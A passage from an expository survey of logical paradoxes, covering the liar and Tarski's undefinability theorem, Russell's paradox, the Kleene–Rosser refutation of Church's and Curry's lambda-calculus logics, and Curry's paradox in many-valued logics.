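2. L ⊢ ¬T⟨L⟩ (fixed point)
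3. T⟨L⟩ ⊢ ¬T⟨L⟩ (from 1 and 2, by cut)
4. ⊢ ¬T⟨L⟩ (from 3, by reductio)
5. ¬T⟨L⟩ ⊢ L (fixed point)
6. ⊢ L (from 4 and 5, by cut)
7. L ⊢ T⟨L⟩ (capture)
8. ⊢ T⟨L⟩ (from 6 and 7, by cut)
9. T⟨L⟩, ¬T⟨L⟩ ⊢ B (explosion)
10. ⊢ B (from 4, 8 and 9, by cut, used twice)

Every logical rule in this derivation is valid in intuitionistic logic. Anyone who gives up excluded middle because of the liar therefore has to give up something else too, usually reductio.

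### Liar sentences outside arithmetic

English can produce a liar sentence without the diagonal lemma. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, used a sentence stating that the sentence on a given page and line of the paper is not true, and placed it on that line. The derivation then needs an empirical premise about what is on the page. Tarski remarked that this premise can be avoided, and in S the diagonal lemma replaces it.

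The self-reference can also pass through other sentences. In *Truth and Proof*, Tarski describes a book of 100 pages with one sentence on each. The sentence on each of the first 99 pages is "The sentence on the next page is true", and the one on page 100 is "The sentence on page 1 is false". We can derive the falsity of the sentence on page 1 from that sentence by 99 uses of release, and derive the sentence from its falsity by 99 uses of capture. It is therefore equivalent to its own falsity, although it refers directly only to the sentence on page 2.

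In his 1944 paper, Tarski traces the contradiction to two assumptions. The first is that the language is "semantically closed", meaning that it has names for its own sentences and a word "true" that applies to them, and that we can assert in it every equivalence of the form "'A' is true if and only if A". The second is that the ordinary laws of logic hold. Tarski rejected semantic closure. He used only one sentence to dismiss a change of logic, and in it he doubted whether such a change was possible.

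### Tarski's undefinability theorem

Arithmetic has ordinary logic and can name its own sentences through coding. If Tarski's diagnosis is right, a consistent arithmetic must therefore lack a truth predicate of its own. We can prove this by assuming that some formula of arithmetic is a truth predicate and running the liar argument on that formula, instead of on a predicate we have added.

Tarski's monograph on truth appeared in Polish in 1933 and in German in 1935, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth*. Salehi (2020), in *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma*, separates two versions of the theorem. The semantic version is that no formula of arithmetic holds of exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic:

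1. Suppose that Γ(y) is such a formula. Then Γ(⟨A⟩) ↔ A is true for every sentence A of arithmetic.
2. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence λ such that λ ↔ ¬Γ(⟨λ⟩) is true.
3. By line 1, Γ(⟨λ⟩) ↔ λ is true.
4. From lines 2 and 3, Γ(⟨λ⟩) ↔ ¬Γ(⟨λ⟩) is true, which is impossible.
5. So there is no such formula.

In the syntactic version, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma has a formula Ψ(y) for which it proves Ψ(⟨A⟩) ↔ A for every sentence A.

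The proof also gives a counterexample to any proposed definition of truth Γ, because λ is either a true sentence that Γ excludes or a false sentence that Γ includes. For example, if Γ(y) is "y is the code of a provable sentence", λ is Gödel's sentence, which is true but unprovable if arithmetic is consistent. If Γ(y) is "y is even" under Santos's coding, where every sentence has an even code, λ is a false sentence that Γ includes.

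Salehi shows that, for truth in the natural numbers, Tarski's theorem and the diagonal lemma imply each other. To derive the lemma from the theorem, let Ψ(y) be any formula. By Tarski's theorem, ¬Ψ(y) does not define truth, so there is a sentence θ whose truth value differs from that of ¬Ψ(⟨θ⟩). There are only two truth values, so θ has the same value as Ψ(⟨θ⟩) and is a fixed point of Ψ.

Some proofs of Tarski's theorem don't use a liar sentence. Salehi outlines one based on Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the least number that no short phrase defines". If arithmetic could define truth, it could also express "some formula with fewer than k symbols defines the number n". With suitable conventions, only finitely many formulas are that short, so there is a least number that none of them defines. Salehi then writes a formula that defines this number. For k = 6ℓ, where ℓ is the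 length of the formula's main part, the formula has only 24 + 5ℓ symbols, which is fewer than k, contradicting the choice of that number. Another proof constructs a function that eventually exceeds every definable function but would itself be definable if truth were. Salehi grants that one can dispute whether the Berry proof is free of circularity, but banning the liar sentence still wouldn't be enough to make truth definable.

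The theorem rules out only definitions that cover every sentence of the language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* gives an example from set theory, where Azriel Levy defined truth for restricted classes of sentences called Σₙ, one class for each number n. The definition for Σₙ is itself a Σₙ formula. No contradiction follows, because the negation of a Σₙ formula need not be Σₙ, and the liar sentence for Levy's definition is outside the class the definition covers. Tarski concluded that we need a stronger language to define truth for the whole language.

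### From Cantor's theorem to Frege's Basic Law V

Russell reached the paradox about sets through Cantor's diagonal argument, in the late spring of 1901. Cantor had proved that there is no largest cardinal number (cardinals measure the sizes of sets, including infinite ones), but Russell believed in a set of everything, which ought to have the largest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* reconstructs his reasoning. Every subset of the universal set is also a member of it, so we can try to pair each set with itself. For any such pairing, Cantor's argument produces a set that is left out, namely the set of things that do not belong to the set paired with them. When each set is paired with itself, this left-out set is the set of all sets that are not members of themselves.

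Ernst Zermelo noticed a similar contradiction sometime between 1897 and 1902. Other people considered these arguments minor until Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege on 16 June 1902. Frege had spent years deriving arithmetic from logic alone, and the second volume of *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (*Basic Laws of Arithmetic*) was in press. Naive comprehension followed from one of his axioms, Basic Law V, by which two concepts have the same extension (roughly, determine the same set) exactly when the same things fall under both. Frege replied that the law was false and hastily wrote an appendix with a repair, which did not work. He eventually abandoned many of the views behind the project.

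Later logicians showed that much of Frege's project can survive without Basic Law V. His derivation of arithmetic still works if we instead take as an axiom that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and the Gs can be paired one to one. The paradox may never have threatened Cantor's theory of sets, because Cantor had already denied that every condition determines a set, as he thought some collections were too large.

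### Russell's set

Let R be {x : x ∉ x}, the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. By naive comprehension, "t ∈ R" and "t ∉ t" follow from each other for any t. Since R is an object, we can take t to be R.

1. R ∈ R ⊢ R ∉ R (comprehension)
2. ⊢ R ∉ R (from 1, by reductio)
3. R ∉ R ⊢ R ∈ R (comprehension)
4. ⊢ R ∈ R (from 2 and 3, by cut)
5. R ∈ R, R ∉ R ⊢ B (explosion)
6. ⊢ B (from 2, 4 and 5, by cut, used twice)

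This derivation does not use excluded middle either, so intuitionistic logic alone does not make naive comprehension consistent. An intuitionist may still reject comprehension because it asserts that a set exists without giving a procedure for constructing it. Brouwer criticised the principle in his 1907 dissertation.

The derivation of Russell's paradox is shorter than the liar's because it needs no coding. The formula ¬T(y) applies to sentences only through their codes, whereas membership relates sets directly. Once comprehension provides the term R, we can put R on both sides of ∈, and the definition of R makes R ∈ R equivalent to its own negation. In the liar, the diagonal lemma first makes L equivalent to ¬T⟨L⟩, and capture and release then make T⟨L⟩ equivalent to ¬T⟨L⟩.

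Restricting comprehension can remove the fixed point in Russell's paradox, because comprehension supplies both the set R and the rules for reasoning about its members. The fixed point in S comes from arithmetic, so it remains even if we drop every principle about truth.

### The premises both derivations share

The table gives the place of each premise in the liar derivation without excluded middle and in the derivation just given for R.

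| Premise | Liar | Russell's paradox |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | L and ¬T⟨L⟩ are equivalent (lines 2 and 5) | R ∈ R and R ∉ R are equivalent (lines 1 and 3) |
| Two-way principle | Release and capture (lines 1 and 7) | Comprehension in both directions (lines 1 and 3) |
| Reductio, which uses its assumption twice | Applied to T⟨L⟩ (line 4) | Applied to R ∈ R (line 2) |
| Cut | Lines 3, 6, 8 and 10 | Lines 4 and 6 |
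| Explosion | Line 9 | Line 5 |

Reductio takes a single line in each derivation, but we can split it into smaller steps to show where contraction comes in. Let A be T⟨L⟩ or R ∈ R, and let ⊥ stand for an absurdity:

1. A ⊢ ¬A (already derived)
2. A, ¬A ⊢ ⊥ (the rule for "not")
3. A, A ⊢ ⊥ (from 1 and 2, by cut)
4. A ⊢ ⊥ (from 3, by contraction)
5. ⊢ ¬A (from 4, since A leads to absurdity)

Without contraction, both derivations stop at line 3, which shows only that two copies of A together lead to absurdity. Both also use the theorem ¬A twice, once to prove A and once to contradict it. Reusing ¬A doesn't need contraction, because its proof has no remaining assumptions and we can repeat it.

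Stephen Yablo's paradox raises doubt about whether the liar needs a fixed point. It uses an endless list of sentences A₀, A₁, A₂, …, each of which means that all the later ones are untrue. Suppose that some Aₙ is true. Then Aₙ₊₁ and all the sentences after it are untrue. But Aₙ₊₁ means that all the sentences after it are untrue, so it is also true, which is a contradiction. Hence no sentence on the list is true. But then all the sentences after A₀ are untrue, which makes A₀ true. No sentence on the list refers to itself or to an earlier one, but logicians disagree about whether the list avoids circularity. The usual construction in arithmetic applies a version of the diagonal lemma to a formula with an extra variable for n, so at least that construction uses a fixed point.

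### The barber, the set and the sentence

If a barber shaves exactly those villagers who do not shave themselves, and he is also a villager, then he shaves himself if and only if he does not. We conclude that no such barber exists, rather than using the contradiction to derive an arbitrary statement, and we give up only a story. A barber from the next village could shave exactly those villagers, since the condition would not apply to him.

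The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reasoning is an instance of a theorem of pure logic:

¬∃y ∀x (Fxy ↔ ¬Fxx).

The theorem rules out the barber if Fxy means "y shaves x", and it rules out R if Fxy means "x is a member of y". The logic is the same in both cases, but most people find the second conclusion harder to accept. W. V. Quine explained this by saying that we are used to presuming that such a set exists but have never presumed that such a barber does. The encyclopedia describes this appeal to habit as unilluminating and cites Nathan Salmon and Saul Kripke for the view that the two cases are closer than Quine allowed.

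The presumption that R exists rests on more than habit, however. We believed in the barber only because someone told us the story, whereas R's existence follows from the same principle that gave us the set of primes below ten. If R doesn't exist, that principle is false, and we need another account of which conditions determine sets. Zermelo's separation axiom, for example, lets a condition select members only from a set we already have, so his theory needs further axioms to establish which sets exist in the first place.

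We can't resolve the liar by denying that the sentence exists. Tarski published one in a journal, and in arithmetic the existence of L is a theorem. We can instead deny that any predicate obeys both capture and release for every sentence. For formulas of arithmetic, this is Tarski's undefinability theorem, and it is no harder to accept than the barber's nonexistence, because the naive view of truth doesn't imply that arithmetic can define "true". But English already has the word "true", which seems to obey both rules.

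Giving up either rule has strange results. If we reject capture and keep everything else, the derivation still reaches line 6, so we have to assert L and also assert that L is not true. If we reject release instead, L still implies both T⟨L⟩, by capture, and ¬T⟨L⟩, by the fixed point. In classical logic we must therefore deny L, but by the fixed point, denying L amounts to asserting T⟨L⟩, that L is true.

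Keeping only one rule may not restore consistency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Liar Paradox*, Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard showed in 1987 that either half of naive truth, in conditional form, is inconsistent with a suitable further principle. Suppose we keep release and add that, for every sentence, either it or its negation is true. L is not true, so its negation is, and release then gives ¬L, although we have already proved L. Suppose instead that we keep capture and add that a sentence and its negation are never both true. We have proved ¬L, so capture makes ¬L true, but L is also true, which contradicts the added principle.

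## The Kleene–Rosser paradox and the failure of the first lambda-calculus logics

Around 1930, Alonzo Church and Haskell Curry each tried to found logic and mathematics on functions instead of sets. Their systems let any function take any object as its argument, including itself. Self-application leads to Russell's paradox, and both logicians planned for that. But in 1935 Stephen Kleene and Barkley Rosser, two of Church's students, used a different paradox to prove the systems trivial.

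### Functions that apply to themselves

Set theory defines a function as a set of ordered pairs, so that squaring is the set of all pairs (x, x²). Seldin (2008), in *The Logic of Curry and Church*, contrasts this with the idea of a function as a rule that takes an input to an output. A rule need not have a fixed set of inputs. For example, the identity function returns whatever it receives, so it returns itself when applied to itself. Church later wrote in *The Calculi of Lambda-Conversion* that nothing prevents a function from being one of its own arguments.

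In these systems a condition is a function. For example, "x is even" is the function that takes 4 to the proposition that 4 is even. Application therefore corresponds to membership. Where set theory has x ∈ y, Church has yx, the function y applied to x. Forming λx.M from a formula M corresponds to naive comprehension.

Church's 1932 system combined lambda notation with symbols for "and", "not", "there is" and a version of "all". It had 37 axioms and five rules, three of which allowed replacing any term in a theorem with a convertible one.

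Curry reached a similar system by another route. When he first read Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* in 1922, he noticed that its rule of substitution was far more complicated than modus ponens. He tried to break substitution into simple steps, using what he called combinators. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haskell Brooks Curry (1900-1982)* lists several, including these:

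- Ix = x
- Kxy = x
- Bxyz = x(yz)
- Wxy = xyy

Combinators can replace variables altogether. The function λx.xx is WI, because WIx = Ixx = xx. If N stands for "not", then λx.¬(xx) is BN(WI), because BN(WI)x = N(WIx) = N(xx).

The system in Curry's 1930 dissertation contained few logical principles, and he proved it consistent. In 1934 he added axioms for equality and implication that were strong enough to give conditional proof. Kleene and Rosser refuted this later system, which people often misdate to 1930.

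### Church's precaution against Russell's paradox

In *A Set of Postulates for the Foundation of Logic* (1932), Church called the two ways he knew to avoid the paradoxes "somewhat artificial". These were Russell's theory of types, which sorts objects into levels and forbids a function from applying to itself, and Zermelo's set theory. Church preferred to let a function be undefined for some arguments. If F is undefined for X, then F(X) is meaningless, neither true nor false.

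Church's main example was Russell's paradox. Let k be the function λf.¬(ff), so that kk converts to ¬(kk). In Church's system k exists, but kk need not be true or false, so we can't begin the argument by cases.

Dropping excluded middle is not enough, because reductio, the principle that a statement is false if it implies a contradiction, can replace it, as it did for the liar. Church allowed for this, remarking that he had to abandon reductio in certain cases, although Brouwer accepts it. But Church kept double-negation elimination, which Brouwer rejects.

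Church also restricted "all" and "if". His formula Π(F, G) means that G is true of everything of which F is true. If F is "x is a positive number" and G is "the reciprocal of x is positive", then Π(F, G) is true even though G is undefined at 0. The usual formula, "for every x, F(x) implies G(x)", needs G to be defined everywhere. To use conditional proof, one must first prove that M holds for some x. If N follows from M, one can then conclude that N holds for every x for which M holds.

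Church did not claim to know that the system was consistent. He proposed to look for "at least an empirical answer" by deriving its consequences in detail. He soon found a contradiction in his own axioms and published a modified list in 1933. He then assigned Kleene to study the theory of natural numbers in the new system.

### Numbers as functions

At the end of the 1933 paper, Church represented each positive integer as the operation of doing something that many times:

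1 = λab.ab, 2 = λab.a(ab), 3 = λab.a(a(ab)).

The numeral 3 takes a function a and an argument b, and applies a to b three times. To add 1 to a number n, we apply a once more, which gives the successor function λnab.a(nab). Applying this function to 1 gives λab.a(1ab). Since 1ab converts to ab, the result is λab.a(ab), which is 2.

Church defined a positive integer as anything that has every property that 1 has and that passes from each thing to its successor. Induction follows directly from this definition. In his dissertation, Kleene proved the two remaining axioms of Peano's arithmetic, that 1 is not a successor and that different numbers have different successors. He also found terms for functions that Church had not expected the system to represent. This success made the system vulnerable to the paradox, which requires a good deal of arithmetic to derive.

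### Richard's paradox

The French mathematician Jules Richard published his paradox in 1905. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradoxes and Contemporary Logic* groups it with Berry's and Grelling's as a paradox about definability. The version given earlier with Yanofsky's work used the digits of real numbers, but a version with functions is closer to what Kleene and Rosser did.

Suppose we list all the English phrases that define a function from positive integers to positive integers, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. Let fₙ be the function that the nth phrase defines, and let d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. If the list began with the four functions below, d would begin as in the last row.

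| | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(n) = n | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| f₂(n) = n² | 1 | **4** | 9 | 16 |
| f₃(n) = 2n | 2 | 4 | **6** | 8 |
| f₄(n) = n + 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | **7** |
| d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

The function d is not f₁, because d(1) is 2 and f₁(1) is 1. It is not f₂, because d(2) is 5 and f₂(2) is 4. In general, d differs from the nth function at n, so d is not on the list. But the English phrase "one more than the value at n of the nth function on the list" defines d, so d must also be on the list. If d were f₅₀, for example, then d(50) would equal both f₅₀(50) and f₅₀(50) + 1.

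The phrase "defines a function in English" is arguably too vague to determine a list. Kleene and Rosser replaced it with a condition that a machine can check. A term belongs on their list if there is a proof in the system that applying the term to a number always gives a number.

### The 1935 proof in stages

Let N(x) mean that x is a positive integer. A term F is provably total if the system proves that N(Fx) holds for every x for which N(x) holds. In outline, the argument is as follows:

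1. Assign code numbers to terms and proofs, as Gödel had done in 1931.
2. Search through the proofs in order. Whenever one of them shows that a term is provably total, add the term to a list: F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on.
3. This search is mechanical, so some lambda term takes each n to the code of Fₙ. Another lambda term turns the code of any term without free variables back into a term convertible with it. Combining the two gives a term E such that En converts to Fₙ for each n.
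4. Prove in the system that N(Enm) holds for all positive integers n and m.
5. Let D be λn.(Enn + 1). By line 4, Enn is always a number, so Dn is too, and D is provably total.
6. D is therefore on the list. Let q be its place, so that Eq converts to D.
7. Then Eqq converts to Dq, which converts to Eqq + 1.
8. By line 4, Eqq is a number, so some number equals its own successor. But the system proves by induction that no number does.

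Every formula follows from this contradiction. Zach notes in *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory* that Church and his students had studied Gödel's paper, the source of the method used in line 1.

Line 4 is the hard part because it requires a single proof that covers every n. For any particular n, the system already has a proof, since Fₙ is on the list only if the system proves that it is total. Peano arithmetic can also describe the list of its provably total functions, but if it is consistent, it can't prove that they are all total, since lines 5 to 8 would then yield a contradiction. According to *History of Lambda Calculus*, Church had used Richard's paradox in 1934 to prove a kind of incompleteness theorem about statements of totality, and this led to the work of Kleene and Rosser.

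Two features of Church's and Curry's logics let them go further than arithmetic. First, propositions are terms, so the decoding term in line 3 works for them too. Given the code of a proposition A, it returns a term convertible with A, which one can then assert. The decoding term therefore behaves like the naive truth predicate T, which no formula of arithmetic does. Second, the logics allow conditional proof, which turns their rules of inference into theorems that state implications. With both features, each system can prove by induction that everything on the list of its own theorems holds, including every theorem that a term is total.

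Church's precaution prevents reasoning about expressions that may be meaningless, but it doesn't block the 1935 argument, which uses only expressions that the system has already proved to be numbers. The proviso on conditional proof is also easy to satisfy, because 1 is a number.

The false step is the theorem that Eqq is a number. To compute Eqq, we look up the term at place q, which is D, and apply it to q. That means finding Eqq and adding 1, so we have to compute Eqq again, and the computation never ends. The conversion in line 7 is harmless, since a term with no value can convert to itself plus 1.

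### Curry's diagnosis

Rosser wrote to Curry in December 1933 that he thought he could prove Church's system inconsistent, and by March 1934 Kleene and Rosser had drafted a proof. On 15 November they sent Curry a manuscript that also covered his own system, and apologized. Four days later Curry replied to the apology, "I do not believe a word of it", and congratulated them.

In the rest of his reply, which Seldin quotes at length, Curry already begins to diagnose the paradox. He had proved in 1934 that every system of the type he called an L system has a generalised form of conditional proof. As he understood it, Kleene and Rosser had shown that every system with this property is inconsistent. A consistent logic must therefore be weaker than an L system, and Curry regarded this as a positive result.

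He then studied the proof in detail, wanting to "lay bare its central nerve". The outcome was a paper of 63 pages, Curry (1941), in *The paradox of Kleene and Rosser*, which traced the contradiction to two kinds of completeness:

- A system is combinatorially complete if any expression M containing a variable x can be turned into a function, that is, if there is a term F such that Fx converts to M.
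- A system is deductively complete if any consequence can be turned into a theorem, that is, if "if A then B" is a theorem whenever B follows from A.

Both properties seem desirable. Without combinatorial completeness, we can write the expression xx but have no term for the function that takes x to xx. Without deductive completeness, we can infer B from A but can't always assert that A implies B. In the argument above, combinatorial completeness supplies the terms E and D, and deductive completeness supplies the conditionals needed for line 4. Curry concluded that no consistent system can have both properties. His conclusion assumes modus ponens and the structural rules, which he did not question.

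The diagnosis was right, but Curry's proof of it was much longer than necessary. In *The inconsistency of certain formal logics* (1942), which reused the title of Kleene and Rosser's paper, he derived triviality from weaker assumptions in a few steps of reasoning about "if", using what he called "an entirely different principle". Seldin reports that Curry had until then blamed the inconsistency on his axioms for "all".

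Curry thought it a mistake to give up combinatorial completeness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry on Curry’s Paradox* explains, he saw an advantage in having the paradoxical terms in his system, because one could then analyse the paradoxes inside it. In his view such a term is meaningful but does not denote a proposition, and the laws of logic apply only to propositions. The difficulty then is to decide which terms denote propositions, and a system needs rules for proving that they do.

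### The short argument with the same name

Many recent accounts use the name "Kleene–Rosser paradox" for a much shorter argument about the function k = λf.¬(ff). This is the term W from the earlier construction of fixed points, with "not" as F, so kk converts to ¬(kk). If the logic has reductio and lets us apply it to kk, we can repeat the derivation for Russell's set, with kk in place of R ∈ R and conversion in place of comprehension, and derive every formula.

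This argument is Russell's paradox with functions in place of sets. It involves no numbers, codes or lists, and it is not the 1935 proof. Kleene and Rosser could not have discovered it, since Church had printed the formula kk in 1932 as what his system was designed to withstand. Curry also discussed the function k in papers of 1934 and 1936, where he hoped to find axioms from which one could not prove that kk is a proposition.

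The short argument applies reductio to kk, so it fails in a system that disallows this step, as Church intended his to do. The long argument avoids expressions like kk and works through arithmetic, which is why it could refute a system designed to avoid Russell's paradox.

### The lambda calculus without the logic

After 1935 Church, Kleene and Rosser kept only the part of the system for forming and converting terms, which is the pure lambda calculus. It has no "not" or "if", and its only theorems are statements that one term converts to another, so consistency here means that some terms cannot be converted to each other.

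Church and Rosser proved this in 1936. Their theorem concerns reduction, which is conversion in the forward direction only. If a term reduces to two different terms, both of those reduce to some common term. With ordinary arithmetic added, for example, (λx.x + x)(2 + 1) becomes 3 + 3 if we do the addition first and (2 + 1) + (2 + 1) if we substitute first, but both reduce to 6. The numerals 1 and 2 don't reduce any further, so they can't reduce to a common term and aren't convertible. The fixed points all remain, but they are harmless because the calculus has no way to assert that they are true or that they are numbers.

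The lambda-calculus turned out to be a theory of computation. By early 1934 Church was convinced that it could represent every effectively calculable function of positive integers, a claim now known as Church's thesis. In *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, Kleene describes lambda-definability as the first of several equivalent exact accounts of the functions for which algorithms exist, followed by those of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing.

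Diagonalisation does not refute Church's thesis, because lambda-definable functions may have no value for some arguments. We can list all the lambda terms, and the diagonal function is on that list but has no value at its own position. If there were an effective test for whether a term has a normal form (one that can't be reduced further), we could make the diagonal function give 1 whenever the test failed, and the contradiction would return. Church proved in 1936 that there is no such test, nor any effective procedure for deciding whether two terms are convertible. These unsolvability results use the same diagonal argument that had proved the 1932 logic inconsistent.

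### Logic after 1935

Church first tried to recover some logic by adding an operator to the pure calculus that tests whether two terms in normal form are the same, giving 2 for "true" and 1 for "false". He proved that system consistent, but then gave up on a logic without types. Curry kept working on one. He planned a series of systems that kept every lambda term but restricted the laws of logic to a class of terms that represent propositions, and he wanted a consistency proof for each.

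The restrictions were hard to get right. Curry's theory of functionality assigned categories to functions but still allowed terms like WWW, which reduces to itself forever by the rule for W. Curry found that the unrestricted theory proved KX(WWW) for an arbitrary X. Since K returns its first argument, KX(WWW) reduces to X, so every X was provable and the theory was trivial. Rosser (1984), in *Highlights of the History of the Lambda-Calculus*, adds that a later system by Curry's student Edward Cogan was also inconsistent. Suitable restrictions did produce consistent systems, but Rosser saw no likelihood that mathematicians would adopt one as a foundation.

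Church's own solution, published in 1940, accepted the kind of restriction he had once found artificial. His simple theory of types has a type o of propositions, a type ι (iota) of individuals, and, for any types α and β, a type α → β of functions from α to β. A function of type α → β can be applied only to an argument of type α. For ff to be well formed, f would therefore need both type α, as the argument, and type α → β, as the function. No type α is the same as α → β, so λf.¬(ff) is not a term and the paradox can't be written down.

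The remaining system is strong enough for classical logic with quantifiers over functions and properties. In Church's version, however, no function applies to everything, so the identity function of the 1932 system becomes a separate function for each type. Per Martin-Löf, Jean-Yves Girard and others later developed richer type theories, and one of these, the calculus of constructions, became the basis of the proof assistant Coq.

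## Curry's paradox and the structure the four paradoxes share

Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then Paris is in Peru". A short argument appears to prove that Paris is in Peru:

1. Suppose that C is true.
2. Then, given what C means, if C is true, Paris is in Peru.
3. So Paris is in Peru (from 1 and 2, by modus ponens).
4. Without the supposition, we can conclude that if C is true, Paris is in Peru (from 1 to 3, by conditional proof).
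5. Line 4 is C itself, so C is true.
6. So Paris is in Peru (from 4 and 5, by modus ponens).

The argument is just as bad when its conclusion is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example "time is infinite", which nobody should be able to prove just by writing down a sentence. No line of the argument contains "not", and it reaches its conclusion without first deriving a contradiction.

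### The five-line lemma

A Curry sentence for P is a sentence C that is interchangeable with C → P. Any theory with such a sentence proves P if it has identity, modus ponens and contraction for the conditional. Contraction is the rule that if A ⊢ A → B, then ⊢ A → B. This result is the encyclopedia's Curry-Paradox Lemma, a close variant of one that Curry proved in 1942.

1. C ⊢ C (identity)
2. C ⊢ C → P (from 1, by the fixed point)
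3. ⊢ C → P (from 2, by contraction for the conditional)
4. ⊢ C (from 3, by the fixed point)
5. ⊢ P (from 3 and 4, by modus ponens)

Line 3 of the informal argument relies on conditional proof and structural contraction. It needs contraction because deriving B from A ⊢ A → B by modus ponens uses A twice. Here, the supposition that C is true supplies both the conditional and its antecedent.

Even identity is dispensable. According to Bimbó (2006), in *Curry-type paradoxes*, Curry later changed the formula so that he no longer needed it. Let D be interchangeable with D → (D → P), and take contraction as an axiom:

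(D → (D → P)) → (D → P).

Replacing the antecedent with D gives D → (D → P), which is interchangeable with D. So D is a theorem, and two uses of modus ponens yield P.

Some Curry sentences are harmless. In classical logic, P → P is a Curry sentence for itself, and it is a theorem anyway. But a truth table shows that C ↔ (C → P) is true only when C and P are both true, so a classical logician who accepts the equivalence must also accept P. Anyone who keeps classical logic must therefore prevent a theory from having Curry sentences for false statements.

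### Curry sentences from sets, truth and functions

Naive comprehension gives a Curry sentence directly. Let c be the set {x : x ∈ x → P}. Then c ∈ c is interchangeable with c ∈ c → P. This is Russell's construction with the condition x ∈ x → P in place of x ∉ x.

For truth, we can apply the diagonal lemma to the formula T(y) → P. This gives a sentence E such that

⊢ E ↔ (T⟨E⟩ → P).

T⟨E⟩ now takes the place of C. Release and the fixed point give T⟨E⟩ ⊢ T⟨E⟩ → P, which is line 2. After contraction, the fixed point turns T⟨E⟩ → P into E, and capture turns E into T⟨E⟩, which is line 4. Capture applies here only to a theorem, so the paradox needs less than naive truth. The argument also works with "knowable" in place of "true", because whatever is knowable is true and whatever we have proved is knowable. The sentence "If this sentence is knowable, then P" thus leads to P. The encyclopedia classes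 this argument as a version of the paradox of the Knower.

In the lambda calculus with an added arrow, let V be λx.(xx → P). Then VV converts to VV → P. Curry's own argument was about terms like VV. Smith (2010) explains in *Curry’s paradox, Lukasiewicz, and Field* that the argument relied on an identity between terms, u = u → b, where later versions use an equivalence between sentences. The fixed-point combinator Y yields a similar term. Curry called Y the "paradoxical combinator", a name Bimbó finds misleading because Y is harmless by itself.

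In *The inconsistency of certain formal logics*, Curry credited the central idea to Carnap, which is puzzling because Carnap's paper contains nothing like the lemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Curry had in mind Carnap's discovery that every formula has a fixed point, which makes it natural to try "if" where Gödel's sentence and the liar sentence use "not". Frederic Fitch published the version for sets in 1952. Peter Geach and Martin Löb independently gave versions in 1955 that use only the concept of truth.

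### Why changing negation is not enough

A logician who rejects explosion can accept the contradictions that the liar and Russell's paradox produce without having to accept every other sentence. This response fails for Curry's paradox, which can yield a falsehood such as "Paris is in Peru" without first producing a contradiction.

Geach used this point to argue that anyone who hoped to save naive truth or naive sets with "a queer sort of negation" must change the elementary rules for "if". Robert Meyer, Richard Routley and Michael Dunn made the same point about relevant logics in 1979. The relevant logics E and R reject explosion, so a contradiction in them need not entail every sentence. But they keep contraction for the conditional, so naive comprehension makes them trivial.

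Meyer, Routley and Dunn also showed that contraction can return through the word "and". Their derivation assumes that C and C ∧ C are interchangeable and that modus ponens holds as a single conditional:

1. ⊢ ((C → P) ∧ C) → P (modus ponens as a conditional)
2. ⊢ (C ∧ C) → P (from 1, by the fixed point)
3. ⊢ C → P (from 2, since C ∧ C is interchangeable with C)
4. ⊢ C (from 3, by the fixed point)
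5. ⊢ P (from 3 and 4, by modus ponens)

Line 1 is harder to give up than contraction. Someone who accepts the inference from A and "if A then B" to B will probably also accept the conditional "if A and (if A then B), then B". But a logician who keeps naive comprehension, ordinary "and" and modus ponens must reject that conditional.

A Curry sentence does contain negation if it uses the conditional of standard mathematics, which treats "if A then B" as ¬A ∨ B. Modus ponens for this conditional is disjunctive syllogism, so rejecting disjunctive syllogism, as many opponents of explosion do, also blocks this form of Curry's paradox.

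### Moh's nested conditional

A third truth value can solve the liar and even the simple form of Curry's paradox. Jan Łukasiewicz introduced one for statements about the future that are not yet settled. Let 1 stand for true, 0 for false and ½ for unsettled. If A and B have the values a and b, then ¬A has the value 1 − a, and A → B has the value 1 − a + b, or 1 if that sum exceeds 1. Only statements with the value 1 are assertible.

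The liar sentence can have the value ½, because 1 − ½ is ½. A Curry sentence C for a false P can also have the value ½, because C → P then has the value 1 − ½ + 0, which is ½. Contraction fails here, since C → (C → P) has the value 1 but C → P has only the value ½.

Moh (1954), in *Logical paradoxes for many-valued systems*, found that this logic fails once we nest the conditional. Let D be equivalent to D → (D → P), with P false:

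| D | D → P | D → (D → P) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first and last columns differ in every row, so D has no possible value. This is also true if P has the value ½. The equivalence can hold only if P is true, so a theory that uses this logic and supplies such a D for every P is trivial. The single conditional lacks contraction, but the double one has it, since A → (A → (A → B)) implies A → (A → B).

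Adding more values only postpones the problem. With n nested conditionals and a false P, the whole conditional has the value n(1 − d) or 1, whichever is smaller, where d is the value of D. D and the conditional have the same value only if d is n/(n + 1). Two nested conditionals therefore need the value ⅔, which a logic with the values 0, ½ and 1 doesn't have, and three need ¾, which is missing from a logic with the values 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. In *Curry’s paradox and ω-inconsistency*, Bacon (2011) states the general result that Łukasiewicz's logic with n + 1 values has contraction for n nested conditionals.

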